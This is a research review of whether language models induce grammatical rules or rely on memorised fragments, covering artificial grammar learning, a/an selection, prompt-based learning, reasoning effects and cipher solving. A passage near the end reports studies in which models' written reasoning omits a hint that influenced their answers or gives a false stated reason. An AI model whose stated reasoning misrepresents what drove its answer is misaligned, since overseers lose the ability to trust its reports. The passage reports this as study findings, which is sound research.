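If a model learned what a whole class of words has in common before it learned about individual words, its general knowledge could not have come from memorised examples. Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, looked for this order in GPT-2 Small during training. They compared verbs such as give, which can precede "to the family", with verbs such as walk, which can precede "to the airport". The model's predictions for the two classes diverged 50 training steps before its predictions for verbs within a class did. For another pair of classes, both divergences occurred at the same time. In a simple program that counted the words after each verb, differences between individual verbs appeared before differences between classes.

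But Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026), in *Exemplars in Disguise*, showed that differences between classes can appear before or after differences within them, even in a pure memoriser. Their simulated learners kept separate counts for each verb and shared nothing between verbs. Differences between classes appeared first in 70% of runs when each new observation changed a learner's predictions only slightly, and in none when single observations had a large effect. The measures partly explain this result, because a difference between classes counts as soon as it is consistent, however small, while a difference within a class has to reach a fixed size.

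The strongest evidence for rules comes from the choice between *a* and *an*, which depends on the next word's sound rather than its spelling, as in *a university* and *an hour*. Kim and Lee (2026) studied three models with one to three billion parameters in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* Using about 9,000 tokens whose spelling and sound agree, they found a weighted combination of the numbers that represent a token that separates words that take *a* from words that take *an*. It also correctly classified nearly all the exceptions, where spelling and sound disagree, with scores of 41 out of 41, 39 out of 41 and 49 out of 50.

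They then created 500 artificial tokens for each model and varied only this feature, and the models switched from "a" to "an". In ordinary sentences, changing the matching feature just before the model chose an article reversed a maximum of 84% to 90% of its choices, depending on the model. Artificial tokens had similar effects on word forms in Korean, Turkish, Italian and French. A learner that relied on overall resemblance to known words would not be expected to switch when only one feature of a word changes.

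These results are good evidence that the models apply one general procedure to many words, but they don't show how a new word gets its value on this feature. A model can learn that "hour" takes "an" by reading "an hour" many times, and the researchers grouped words by the article that precedes them in Wikipedia. The feature could therefore be a memory of which article usually precedes each word. For the artificial tokens, the researchers set the value themselves. When they asked the models whether such a token began with a vowel sound, the feature had only a weak and inconsistent effect on the answers. Kim and Lee call the behaviour rule-like but don't claim that the models apply a symbolic rule.

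A model may also use both methods for the same word. To choose between "a" and "an" before an invented word such as "eubric", it could infer the opening sound by analogy with "European" and "eulogy", then apply the rule that "a" comes before a consonant sound.

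## Learning a grammar from strings in the prompt

Putting the training strings in the prompt makes the test much like Reber's. The model receives a few dozen strings from an unfamiliar grammar and then judges new ones, whereas fine-tuning usually repeats the same strings many times. An experimenter can also write a new grammar for each prompt, so it matters less that nobody can search a commercial model's training data.

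The main difference from Reber's experiment is that the training strings stay in view during the test, so a model can refer back to every pair and triple of symbols. This makes explanations based on fragments or similar instances more plausible for a model with a prompt than for a person.

### Three human experiments in a prompt

In *Implicit In-Context Learning*, Xiaomeng Ma and Qihui Xu ran three psychology experiments designed for people on two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3-mini. OpenAI built o3-mini to reason before it answers, but the researchers set its reasoning effort to low. Both models are much weaker than current ones.

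In one experiment, models saw the plurals of nine made-up nouns and then gave plurals for six new ones. Some of the nine took the regular ending -ka, and each of the others had its own ending. When five of the nine were regular, o3-mini used -ka for the new nouns 76% of the time, compared with 65% for adults. When only three were regular, o3-mini used it 57% of the time, compared with 52% for adults. GPT-4o used -ka much less, 42% of the time with five regular nouns and 5% with three. A new noun has no correct plural in this language, so the results show how the models extend a pattern but not whether they learned the right rule.

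The marker-word experiment is closer to artificial grammar learning. Each sentence has two phrases, each a marker word followed by a content word. In one version, the marker "alt" goes with six content words, such as "deech", and "erd" goes with six others, such as "hift". The phrases can come in either order, so "alt deech erd hift" and "erd hift alt deech" are both grammatical, but "alt hift erd deech" is not. Another version has four markers and six content words. The models saw 24 sentences and then judged 96 test sentences, half of them grammatical, without feedback. The figures for people come from Valian and Coulson's original experiment, published in 1988.

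| Who judged the sentences | Grammatical sentences rejected | Ungrammatical sentences accepted |
|---|---|---|
| People, two markers | 7% | 26% |
| People, four markers | 11% | 39% |
| GPT-4o | about 40% | none |
| o3-mini | nearly all | none |

People often accepted wrong pairings such as "alt hift", but almost never accepted a sentence with its words in the wrong order. The models accepted no ungrammatical sentences and rejected many grammatical ones. When Ma and Xu asked o3-mini how it had judged the sentences, some of its answers included the explanation that a correct sentence "must match one of the examples". This explanation fits the model's verdicts, but may not describe how it reached them.

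o3-mini rejected nearly every sentence, so it scored about 50%, no better than guessing. This score doesn't show that it had learned nothing, because when the researchers gave it ungrammatical sentences and asked for corrections, it succeeded in almost every case by referring to the training sentences. Its judgements may mainly reflect how it interpreted the word "correct". That interpretation was reasonable enough, since the instructions never mentioned rules or the possibility that a new sentence could be correct.

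GPT-4o showed a different mismatch, rejecting every wrong pairing but failing afterwards to explain which content words went with which marker. Memory of familiar word pairs can explain this result, even though it resembles the unconscious rule learning that Reber described. The grammar allows only 24 pairs of adjacent words, and each occurs three times on average in the training sentences. Every ungrammatical test sentence contains a pair outside this set, so a learner that knew only the pairs it had seen could score close to 100%.

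In their finite-state experiment, Ma and Xu tested GPT-4o and o3-mini on the two grammars that Alamia and colleagues had taught to people. The models judged 120 strings in six blocks and received feedback after each answer. Both models improved over the blocks and did better on the simpler grammar, as people had. GPT-4o was somewhat more accurate than o3-mini.

Ma and Xu conclude that how closely models resemble people depends on the kind of linguistic pattern. But the experiments also differed in their instructions. In the finite-state experiment, models were told that half the strings were grammatical, and the feedback would have corrected a model that rejected every string. The marker-word prompt lacked both this information and any such correction. Repeating the marker-word experiment with the fuller instructions would show how much of o3-mini's failure came from the grammar.

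The feedback also makes the improvement hard to interpret. Every allowed string had a forbidden counterpart in the same block that differed by one letter. A learner that noticed this could use the feedback on the first string of each pair to classify the second. It would score 75% on average by guessing only on the first, without knowing anything about the grammar. Afterwards the models answered questions about which letters tend to come first or last and which tend to follow a given pair of letters. These questions test knowledge of fragments and positions, which a learner can have without knowing the whole grammar.

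Ma and Xu ran each model 15 times on each finite-state grammar, but used only three random sets of strings, with five runs on each. They set GPT-4o to give its most probable answer every time, so its repeated runs on the same set should barely differ, and its effective sample size is closer to three than to 15.

### Verdicts and probabilities

Whether a learner accepts a string depends on how well it can tell allowed strings from forbidden ones and on how sure it must be before accepting one. Psychologists call a general tendency to accept or reject "response bias". If a learner accepts every string whose familiarity exceeds some cut-off, raising the cut-off makes it reject more strings of both kinds without changing what it knows. If o3-mini's cut-off was very high, it could have found every grammatical sentence more familiar than every ungrammatical one and still scored 50%.

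An experimenter can avoid the cut-off by comparing the probabilities a model gives the strings, which also works with models that can't answer the question. *Large language models have learned to use language* (Lupyan, 2025) discusses base models, which are trained only to predict text. Surprisal can reveal which sentences such a model treats as grammatical, even though the model seems unable to give an explicit verdict. After a little fine-tuning, models seem able to judge grammaticality separately from meaning, even when the fine-tuning examples include no such judgements. That suggests the fine-tuning teaches the model how to report its knowledge more than it teaches grammar.

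Probability is also an imperfect measure of grammaticality, because an unusual sentence can be grammatical but improbable. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) instead tests a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input. The probe classified natural sentences more accurately than string probability did, and one trained on English also worked for other languages. Comparing probabilities can therefore understate what a model has learned. But a probe could learn an artificial grammar by itself, so an experimenter would have to check for this, as well as train the probe on some strings and test it on others.

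Asking a model to produce strings also avoids the need for it to judge whether strings are grammatical. RegBench, as described in *ZeroS* (2026), puts 10 to 20 strings from a new finite-state language in each prompt and measures how often the model predicts an allowed next symbol. A model can do well by choosing common continuations and never has to reject anything. In *Artificial Grammar Learning*, Košmrlj, Thoma and Mueller (2025) plan to have about 60 adults generate new strings and to compare their performance with that of language models. In their pilot data, people did better than the models. In any such test, the experimenter has to exclude copies of the training strings, which a model can easily produce while they are still in the prompt.

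### Ranking allowed strings above near misses

Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, used probabilities to compare fine-tuning with learning from a prompt. They gave 18 openly available models, with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters, between 1 and 1,024 training strings by either method, then tested them on 1,024 other strings from the same language. The prompts contained only strings and separators such as semicolons.

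The models' loss on the held-out strings fell as the number of training strings grew, but it also fell on strings that broke the grammar slightly. Better prediction of grammatical strings is therefore weak evidence that a model can distinguish them from ungrammatical ones.

Their discriminative test measures this directly. The researchers take allowed strings and add, delete or replace a token at a random position. They use a parser, a program that checks whether the grammar's rules can produce a string, to confirm that each result is forbidden. The model does well to the extent that it gives allowed strings a lower loss per token than these forbidden ones.

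The score is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC. The curve shows, for every possible cut-off, what share of the allowed strings and what share of the forbidden ones a learner would accept. The area under it has a simpler meaning. If $L_a$ is the loss of a randomly chosen allowed string and $L_f$ that of a randomly chosen forbidden one, then

$$\text{AUC} = P(L_a < L_f) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(L_a = L_f)$$

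An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose three allowed strings have losses of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.1, and three near misses have losses of 0.9, 1.2 and 1.3. The allowed string has the lower loss in eight of the nine pairs of an allowed string and a near miss, so the AUC is 0.89. If the model accepted only strings with a loss below 0.5, it would reject all six and its accuracy would be 50%.

Every model exceeded 0.99 after fine-tuning on enough strings, such as 512. Results varied much more with prompts. The table gives averages for one language. Its columns aren't directly comparable, because the fine-tuning averages include training lists of up to 1,024 strings, while the prompts had at most 32, the most that would fit in a prompt for every model.

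| Models | Fine-tuning | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| Qwen | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| Mistral | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| OPT | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| Gemma | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Pythia | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Llama-3 | 0.88 | 0.59 |

When Ghosh and colleagues compared fine-tuning with prompting on the same number of strings, fine-tuning did better for most models, and its lead grew with more strings. Three models of about seven billion parameters, from the Qwen, Mistral and Llama-2 families, did nearly as well with prompting. A larger or newer model wasn't always better at learning from a prompt. Mistral-7B beat Mistral-12B, and Llama-2-7B beat Llama-3.1-8B.

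Fine-tuning and prompting also made different strings difficult. The losses from the two methods were positively correlated, but the correlation tended to fall as the number of training strings grew. Models can therefore reach similar scores with the two methods without learning the same things.

A high AUC still doesn't show that a model has learned the rules. Every string in this language consists of the blocks 31, 123, 65, 645, 87 and 987, and the grammar restricts their order. Only 27 of the 81 possible pairs of adjacent digits can occur, so a random edit will usually create an illegal pair. By a rough count, 95% of the near misses made by replacing a digit contain one, as do 88% of those made by adding a digit and 74% of those made by deleting one. A learner that knew only the legal pairs, and guessed when a string contained no illegal pair, would have an AUC of about 0.93 if the three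 kinds of edit were equally common. The fine-tuned models' AUC of 0.99 suggests that they had learned more than pairs, but knowledge of longer fragments might be enough to explain it. Near misses made only of legal pairs, like VRXV in the older experiments, would be a much harder test.

### Other languages and other tokens

Ghosh and colleagues also tested the models on five languages they made by changing one to five of the original rules. Fine-tuned and prompted models did about equally well on these, and both did well only on the language with one changed rule. The researchers conclude that the advantage of fine-tuning doesn't extend beyond the training language.

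It's less clear what a good learner should do on this test. The first change replaces the block 123 with 132, which the training language never allowed, and at least 97% of the strings in the new language contain 132. A learner that had worked out the original rules exactly would reject those strings. Failure therefore doesn't show that a model missed the original rules, though success may show that it learned the order of the blocks and can accept an unfamiliar one.

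The researchers wrote the same grammars with digits, with letters, and with tokens that were in the model's vocabulary but rarely appeared in its training data. A learner that relied only on the patterns in the prompt should do equally well with all three. Fine-tuned models were fairly stable, but when Qwen-2.5-7B learned from a prompt, it did worst with the rare tokens, and changing the tokens affected its scores more than changing the grammar. Familiar sequences may be part of the reason. One grammar included the blocks 123 and 987, which became abc and ihg in letters, so the model could predict parts of them before seeing any training strings, which it couldn't do with rare tokens. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the comparison also included a second grammar with blocks such as 293 and 961, which don't follow counting order.

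*Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) trained a Transformer entirely on generated sequences, with no real text, so the model could not rely on earlier knowledge of a language. Its predictions of Wikipedia articles in six languages still improved steadily as the prompt grew, while its weights stayed fixed. A model can therefore learn regularities from a prompt in a language it was not trained on. Much of the improvement could come from learning common words and fragments, since predicting that "u" will follow "q" in English doesn't require grammar.

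### Copying what is in the prompt

If a model can find a whole string in its prompt, it should predict that string much better than a new one. Strings in Ghosh and colleagues' main language have about 50 digits. Even with 1,536 strings in the prompt, a model that copied perfectly could usually identify the matching string from its first 20 or so digits and predict the rest.

The researchers measured the loss on strings already in the prompt and on new strings. In most models, the two losses converged as the prompt grew, and adding more strings stopped lowering them. The exceptions were the Llama-2 and OPT models, whose context windows filled up before the losses met. In the other models, having the exact string in a long prompt eventually gave little advantage, so they were evidently not copying whole strings successfully, though they could still have been using fragments.

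Measuring loss can reveal when a model copies strings from the prompt, but a model may also copy part of a similar example when it answers a new question. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, designed prompts in which such partial copying gives the wrong answer. One prompt defines four endings: -il for small, -or for big, -um for one and -nak for many. It then shows three of the four combinations on made-up words, including "zud-or-um" for one big zud, and asks for the word for many big wugs. Combining the endings for big and many gives the correct answer, "wug-or-nak", while copying both endings from "zud-or-um" gives "wug-or-um".

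Six of the 17 openly available models clearly favoured the copied answer, eight clearly favoured the correct one, and three were in between. Size didn't determine the result, since Pythia-12B copied and the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B didn't. When a model had to rank all four possible combinations, guessing would score 25% and always copying would score zero, so a score below chance is a sign of copying.

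Yang and colleagues then stopped the models from using particular words in the prompt when they answered. Answers from models that copied depended most on the misleading ending in the example, while answers from models that combined the endings depended most on the word in the question that called for a different ending. OLMo-2-7B's answers came to depend more on the question than on the example between 336 and 630 billion tokens into training. Its accuracy exceeded chance only after about 1.5 trillion tokens, and it began to write the missing form reliably without a list of options at about 3.6 trillion.

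A small model trained to ignore the misleading ending in the parts of its network that most promoted copying still could not combine the endings to produce the missing form. A larger model went from almost never writing the correct form to nearly always doing so after further training in which 3% of the material was documents that define endings and ask questions about them. Similar training of five models with seven or eight billion parameters produced no general improvement on other tasks that involve combining parts.

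These prompts state what each ending means, so they test whether a model can apply a rule rather than infer one from strings alone. An experimenter could apply the same idea to an artificial grammar by choosing test strings for which the most similar training string suggests the wrong answer. The biconditional grammar makes this easy.

### Models against a fragment matcher

A language model can score well above chance and still do worse than simple copying would. Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama (2025), in *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning*, therefore compared language models with programs that only match fragments. They generated random finite-state grammars with three states and the letters a, b and c. Each prompt contained 30 allowed strings of ten letters, followed by a five-letter opening that none of those strings shared. The model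 had to add one to five letters to make an allowed string.

The fragment programs take the last few letters of the unfinished string, find the same letters in the examples, and copy the most common ending. If they find no match, they try a shorter fragment. Another program tries every possible three-state grammar, keeps those that fit all the examples, and chooses the ending that most of them allow.

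| Method | Allowed completions |
|---|---|
| Random letters | 53.3% |
| GPT-5 | 77.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.8% |
| One common ending, whatever the string's first letters | 84.7% |
| Matching the last three letters or fewer | 89.6% |
| Matching the last five letters or fewer | 91.7% |
| All possible three-state grammars | 100.0% |

The last row shows that the examples almost always contain enough information to find a correct answer. A rule learner could therefore score nearly 100%, but a fragment matcher gets 91.7%, which leaves only about eight percentage points for detecting knowledge of the rules. Even a program that ignores the beginning of the string gets 84.7%, because in many of these grammars certain endings are acceptable whatever came before. The two language models scored well above the level for random letters, but did worse than methods that don't use the rules.

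GPT-5's score is a poor guide to what current models can do, because the model dates from August 2025 and Gupta and colleagues tested it on only 30 grammars (95% confidence interval 71.6% to 84.0%). The prompt also didn't specify what kind of problem the model had to solve. When the researchers described the hidden states as rooms with doors between them, GPT-5's score rose to 87.5%.

Putting commas between the letters in the prompt, so that every model received each letter separately, lowered accuracy. Separators used to control what counts as a symbol may therefore also make the task harder.

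*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) also tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 models on sequences from a random walk, which moves at random between neighbouring points in a hidden layout, such as a line, and records the symbol at each one. Most of these models predicted the next symbol reasonably well. They had more trouble using the layout for a different task, though they did better than openly available models, especially when the layout was a line. Each step of a random walk depends only on the current point, so a learner can predict the next symbol just by knowing which pairs of symbols occur together, but to use the layout it has to work out how those pairs fit together.

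## Rule complexity when the learner can reason explicitly

Reber wanted grammars that people could not work out consciously, so that any success would have to come from another kind of learning. A current language model can write pages of reasoning before it answers, and many models can also write and run programs. A grammar that a student cannot work out in ten minutes with a booklet may be easy for such a model. For example, Gupta and colleagues used three-state grammars, of which only 78,786 exist. A program can check every one against the examples, which nobody could do by hand.

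### How complexity affects people

Schiff and Katan (2014), in *Does complexity matter?*, collected 56 experiments on ten finite-state grammars and compared people's accuracy with each grammar's topological entropy. This measures how fast the number of possible sequences grows as they get longer. If $w_n$ is the number of different sequences of $n$ symbols that the grammar can produce, then

$$h = \lim_{n\to\infty} \frac{\ln w_n}{n}$$

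For the standard grammar, $h$ is 0.761 if allowed strings follow one another endlessly, with a marker after each. In the long run, each extra symbol multiplies the number of possible sequences by $e^{0.761}$, or about 2.14. The factor would be six if any of the five letters or the marker could follow any symbol.

The table averages the accuracies that Schiff and Katan list for six of the ten grammars.

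| Grammar | Topological entropy | Experiments | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reber, 1969 | 0.560 | 2 | 65.2% |
| Reber, 1967 | 0.602 | 10 | 62.5% |
| Knowlton and Squire, 1996 | 0.740 | 12 | 60.8% |
| Standard grammar | 0.761 | 12 | 59.4% |
| Brooks and Vokey, 1991 | 0.856 | 11 | 57.5% |
| Witt and Vinter, 2011 | 0.916 | 2 | 50.0% |

Entropy and accuracy had a correlation of −.85 across the averages for the ten grammars. Across the 56 separate experiments the correlation was −.40, and it shrank to −.32 when Schiff and Katan gave more weight to the more precise experiments. At −.32, complexity accounts for about 10% of the variance in accuracy. Age also contributes to the correlation across averages, because the only learners of the most complex grammar were children aged five to seven. Without that grammar, this correlation weakens to about −.75.

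Topological entropy measures the variety of strings a grammar allows, which is different from how hard its rules are to find. A grammar with no rules would have the highest entropy. The biconditional grammar with six letters allows 1,296 strings, each with eight letters and an end marker, so its entropy is ln(1,296)/9, or 0.80. That is barely above the standard grammar's entropy and below that of Brooks and Vokey's grammar, yet people who only memorised biconditional strings learned little or nothing about the rules.

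Schiff and Katan also left out people who had been told to look for rules, because too few experiments had tested them, so their results can't show whether complexity harms deliberate reasoning more than other kinds of learning. *Which Neural Network Architecture matches Human Behavior in Artificial Grammar Learning?* (2019) cites earlier evidence that people are more likely to process complex grammars implicitly, and links this to the limited capacity of working memory. That limit matters much less for a model that writes down its reasoning and can look back at it.

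### When reasoning lowered accuracy

More reasoning doesn't always help. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) looked for tasks where step-by-step reasoning makes models perform worse, starting with tasks where deliberate thought makes people perform worse, including artificial grammar learning. In a 1993 experiment by Fallshore and Schooler, people who put their thoughts into words classified strings less accurately. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that not every study finds such harm.

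The researchers generated 100 finite-state grammars with six states each. For every grammar, they showed the model 15 allowed strings of up to eight letters and asked whether each of 44 new strings was allowed, using a separate prompt for each new string. Half of the new strings were allowed, and the researchers made the other half by changing one letter of an allowed string. In one version of the prompt, the model had to answer only "Yes" or "No", and in the other it was asked to reason first.

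| Model | Immediate answer | Reasoning first | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.5% | 64.4% | −23.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70.7% | 62.7% | −8.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.0% | 62.0% | −6.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9% | 67.7% | +1.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.9% | 57.1% | −8.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 60.5% | 58.3% | −2.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.7% | 57.9% | −1.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5% | 51.5% | −2.0 |

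Seven of the eight models did worse when they reasoned. The largest difference Liu and colleagues report is 36.3 points, but it is between two different models. On 440 of the problems, GPT-4o scored 94.0% when answering immediately, while o1-preview, which OpenAI had trained to reason before answering, scored 57.7%. The gap may reflect other differences between the models as well as reasoning.

A cleaner comparison uses GPT-4o alone. On 440 problems from ten grammars, it scored 94.0% when it answered immediately and 62.5% when it reasoned step by step. It scored 64.5% with a more elaborate method, writing five lines of thought and then voting for the best. These ten grammars seem to have been unusually easy for immediate answers, since GPT-4o scored 87.5% that way on the full set.

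The test strings don't support the conclusion that GPT-4o had learned the rules and that reasoning then stopped it from applying them. Liu and colleagues drew the letter for each arrow at random from the whole alphabet, so most letters probably appear on only one or two arrows of a grammar. When every arrow has its own letter, the last letter read reveals the current state, so every forbidden string contains an illegal pair of adjacent letters or has the wrong letter at the beginning or end. A model could do well with immediate answers by reacting to unfamiliar pairs, and reasoning may have disrupted this reaction rather than any knowledge of the rules.

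The low scores are surprising because a model that reasoned well could list the pairs in the 15 training strings and check each test string against the list. Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*. They added hidden rules to chess, poker, dice games and blackjack, and found that reasoning models were often worse than non-reasoning models at working out the rules. Models could divide the problem into the wrong parts, solve a part incorrectly or sum up wrongly at the end. Better-structured reasoning improved accuracy without retraining, so the problem seems to be how these models reasoned rather than reasoning itself.

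The later evidence on artificial grammars is indirect. In *Implicit In-Context Learning*, GPT-4o was somewhat more accurate than the reasoning model o3-mini, which ran at low effort. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) builds on the 2024 result to test whether reasoning also changes models' scores on tests of implicit bias. Liu and colleagues kept the 36.3-point figure when they published their study in 2025, but described the effects on some other tasks as mixed. The drop was found in models from 2024, and current models may not show it.

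### Finding a rule and applying it

A model that classifies strings by deduction has to find the rule and then apply it, and it can fail at either step. *Inductive Linguistic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2024) cites earlier work in which models proposed rules well but did not apply them consistently. Misclassifying a held-out string is therefore weak evidence that a model has not found the rule.

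In *RELIC*, Petty, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested rule application alone by putting a complete context-free grammar in the prompt and asking the model whether that grammar could produce a given string. For example, if S expands into A B, A into C D and B into E F, and the symbols C, D, E and F become the words t43, t51, t66 and t72, the grammar produces "t43 t51 t66 t72" but not "t51 t43 t66 t72". The prompt contained no example strings, because a model might use them to guess from common fragments instead of following the rules.

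The researchers generated 200 grammars with up to 500 rules for combining symbols, and strings of up to 50 words. They tested eight models, with these results:

| Model | Accuracy (chance is 50%) |
|---|---|
| o3 | 70.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 63.4% |
| o4-mini | 59.2% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 54.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.9% |
| Three small open models | 47.9% to 48.8% |

Within these averages, most models did well with small grammars and short strings, but accuracy fell steeply as the grammars grew, roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of rules. Every model was at or below chance as the number of rules approached 500. Longer strings were also harder, with the sharpest fall somewhere between five and 15 words, depending on the model. The forbidden strings were random sequences of words, which should be easier to reject than strings that almost follow the rules.

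Standard methods of checking a string against such a grammar take a number of steps proportional to

$$G \cdot \ell^3$$

where $G$ is the number of rules and $\ell$ the length of the string. Doubling the length therefore means about eight times as much work. The models did not increase their reasoning to match. The amount they wrote peaked while the strings were still short, at around a tenth of the permitted maximum, and then declined. In the GPT-4.1 models, whose reasoning the researchers could read, attempts to derive the string gave way to guesses based on features such as its length.

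With 500 rules and 50 words, the formula gives about 62 million steps. No model could write out that many, but an ordinary computer can carry them out quickly, and Petty and colleagues used a program to check that their forbidden strings were forbidden. A grammar can therefore be too complex for a model that has to reason in text but easy for the same model if it can run code. *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a wider range of grammars. Larger models and more reasoning improved results, but reliable performance would have required too much computation, so the paper attributes the failures to inefficiency rather than an absolute limit.

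The accuracy figures from *RELIC* are already old, since Petty and colleagues ran OpenAI's models in April 2025, but long strings still require the same amount of work.

Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, also gave models rules without examples, but wrote the rules in ordinary English. The rules defined invented languages with features rare or absent in real ones, so familiar word patterns would often lead to the wrong output. The researchers wanted to test a strong version of the "stochastic parrot" view, which holds that superficial statistics, such as which words often occur together, can explain everything a language model writes.

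GPT-4o, OLMo, a Llama model without instruction training, and Qwen with and without reasoning produced 50 outputs for each rule. For every rule, at least one model clearly followed it, and for most rules most models did. Some translations into an invented language matched the answer key exactly, though the tasks were hard and the models' success varied widely.

Because the prompts contained no examples, the models had no strings to copy from or compare with. This makes the study better evidence against recall than a high score on held-out strings would be. However, the researchers told the models the rules, so the study tests a different ability. A model might follow a described rule perfectly and still be unable to discover it from 20 strings. Zimmerman and colleagues present their results as proof that such abstraction exists in these models, not as a measure of how often it occurs.

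### What historical ciphers show

Some of the best evidence that models can discover rules comes from old ciphers. Antal, Pavuk and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o on encrypted historical postcards, mostly in simple substitution ciphers, and report that ChatGPT solved selected typical examples. A simple substitution cipher always replaces a given letter with the same other letter or symbol. A solver looks for replacements that turn the text into a known language, much as Redington and Chater's models searched for a translation that made every fragment familiar.

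AI soon solved more difficult ciphers. The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026) describes how the engineer Carter Church used GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals. The model took six hours, and Church needed to know very little about codebreaking. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps a list of unsolved ciphers, said in October 2026 that people using AI had cracked most of them since mid-September.

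Napoleon's letter had gone unread partly because hardly anyone had tried to decode it. Doing so without digital tools might have taken weeks, according to The Straits Times, and Church said historians usually have more important problems. Tomokiyo's list is stronger evidence, since it includes puzzles that codebreakers had long failed to solve. An experimenter can't assume that a model will miss a rule just because people have.

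However, a cipher conceals meaningful text, so a model that knows French can use common French words and letter sequences to guide its search, and can tell when it has succeeded. In Live Science's *AI decodes 217-year-old secret letter ordered by Napoleon* (2026), Church says there is "essentially zero chance" that a wrong key would produce coherent text that fits the history. Tomokiyo expects some of the remaining ciphers to stay unsolved for years because AI has less related material to use.

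Strings such as MTTV have no meaning, so nothing in them confirms that a model has found the right grammar. The standard grammar and a list of legal first letters and letter pairs both accept all 20 training strings, but they disagree about VRXV, and a model that has seen only the training strings can't check which is right. It can choose the simpler explanation, but the experimenter may have intended the other.

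Even a cipher may be a weak check if it is short. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher*, reports that Claude Fable 5.1 solved a 370-year-old cipher in 44 minutes. A reader replied with a link to a claimed refutation. That cipher has only two lines, compared with about two dozen in Napoleon's letter, and with less text it is more likely that several keys will produce something readable.

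### Whether explicit deduction spoils the test

Reber claimed that people learn rules without trying and without being aware of it. If a model works out the grammar in writing, its results provide no evidence for or against that kind of learning, so the test no longer serves Reber's purpose.

Explicit reasoning doesn't invalidate a test of rule learning against memorisation. A learner that has worked out the grammar can reject VRXV and accept an allowed string made of unfamiliar triples. Judging strings by their resemblance to the examples would not reliably give these answers. Working out the grammar counts as rule induction whether or not the learner reasoned deliberately. In Johnstone and Shanks's experiments, the people who learned the biconditional grammar were those who had tested hypotheses about it.

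A model can reason in writing without inducing a rule. It can list every letter pair in the training strings, check VRXV pair by pair, and accept it, which is still fragment matching, however careful. A model might also recognise the standard strings from psychology articles and write out Reber's diagram from memory. It would then classify every string correctly using a rule it had recalled, not one it had inferred from the examples. Using a new grammar makes this much less likely, but added complexity alone does not.

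Experimenters can't stop people from reasoning, so they relied on grammars complex enough to make reasoning useless. With many models they can control the reasoning directly by demanding a one-word answer, as Liu and colleagues did, or they can measure surprisal without asking for an answer. Requiring an immediate answer rules out written deduction, however simple the grammar, but the answer isn't necessarily "implicit" in Reber's sense, because a model does a lot of computation before producing even one word.

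A model's score with reasoning and code shows whether it can work out a new rule, but may be a poor guide to how it behaves when it has to answer at once. GPT-4o's scores of 64.4% and 87.5% suggest that a score from immediate answers can also be a poor guide to performance with reasoning and code. To predict how a model will behave in use, an evaluator should test it with the tools and amount of reasoning it will have there.

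### Stated and actual strategies

A model's written reasoning may not show whether it used a rule. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested how far such reasoning can be trusted by putting a hint in the prompt, identifying the answers it influenced, and counting how often the model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, did so for 74.8% of those answers, so its reasoning left out a known influence on about a quarter of them.

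An earlier study by Chen and colleagues put the figure for DeepSeek-R1 at 39%. The difference may be due to more explicit hints in the newer study, a broader definition of acknowledgement, or changes to the model. Because the figure nearly doubled between the two studies, researchers could not reliably use it to estimate what proportion of the explanations from an artificial-grammar test to believe.

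Petty and colleagues argue that the risk of misleading reasoning was low in their study, because it arises mostly when something in the prompt pushes the model towards an answer. This argument is reasonable for prompts without examples, but weaker when the prompt contains training strings, because a test string's resemblance to one of them could influence the model's verdict without appearing in its explanation, as a hint can. The researchers couldn't read the full reasoning of o3 and o4-mini, and inferred a change of strategy from how much the models wrote.

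Reasoning can also look rule-based and be wrong. Petty and colleagues had GPT-5 classify the reasoning as rule-based or guesswork, and they warn that it may have labelled too much as rule-based, because some of those answers may contain mistakes. In one case a model correctly rejected a string, but its stated reason was that the string lacked a particular symbol, which the grammar did not contain.

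The same caution applies to simpler explanations, such as o3-mini's answer that a correct sentence must match an example, and to the marks people made on strings in the study by Dulany and colleagues.

An experimenter can still use a stated rule as a prediction, as Dulany and colleagues did with people's marks. A model's rule is often precise enough to turn into a program that can classify all the test strings. If the program accepts VRXV and the model rejects it, the model must have relied on something else or misapplied its rule. If they agree on every string, including those that letter pairs and whole-string similarity would misclassify, the stated rule is at least a good guide to what the model will accept, though the model may still have used a different method.

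## Building the test for large-scale model evaluation

Psychologists often wrote one list of strings and gave it to every participant. An evaluator who wants to compare many language models has to generate grammars and strings automatically, so a mistake in the generating program affects every score. The evaluator first has to decide where the grammars come from.

### Grammars the model has not read

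Reber's own grammars are a poor choice because the answers are easy to find online. A Willamette University course page, *Reber Grammar*, shows one grammar's diagram with five strings that follow it and five that don't. *Reber grammar generation and validation* (dsalaj, 2018) provides code that generates and checks strings from a version in which an early letter determines a late one. A model that has read such pages may recall the diagram.

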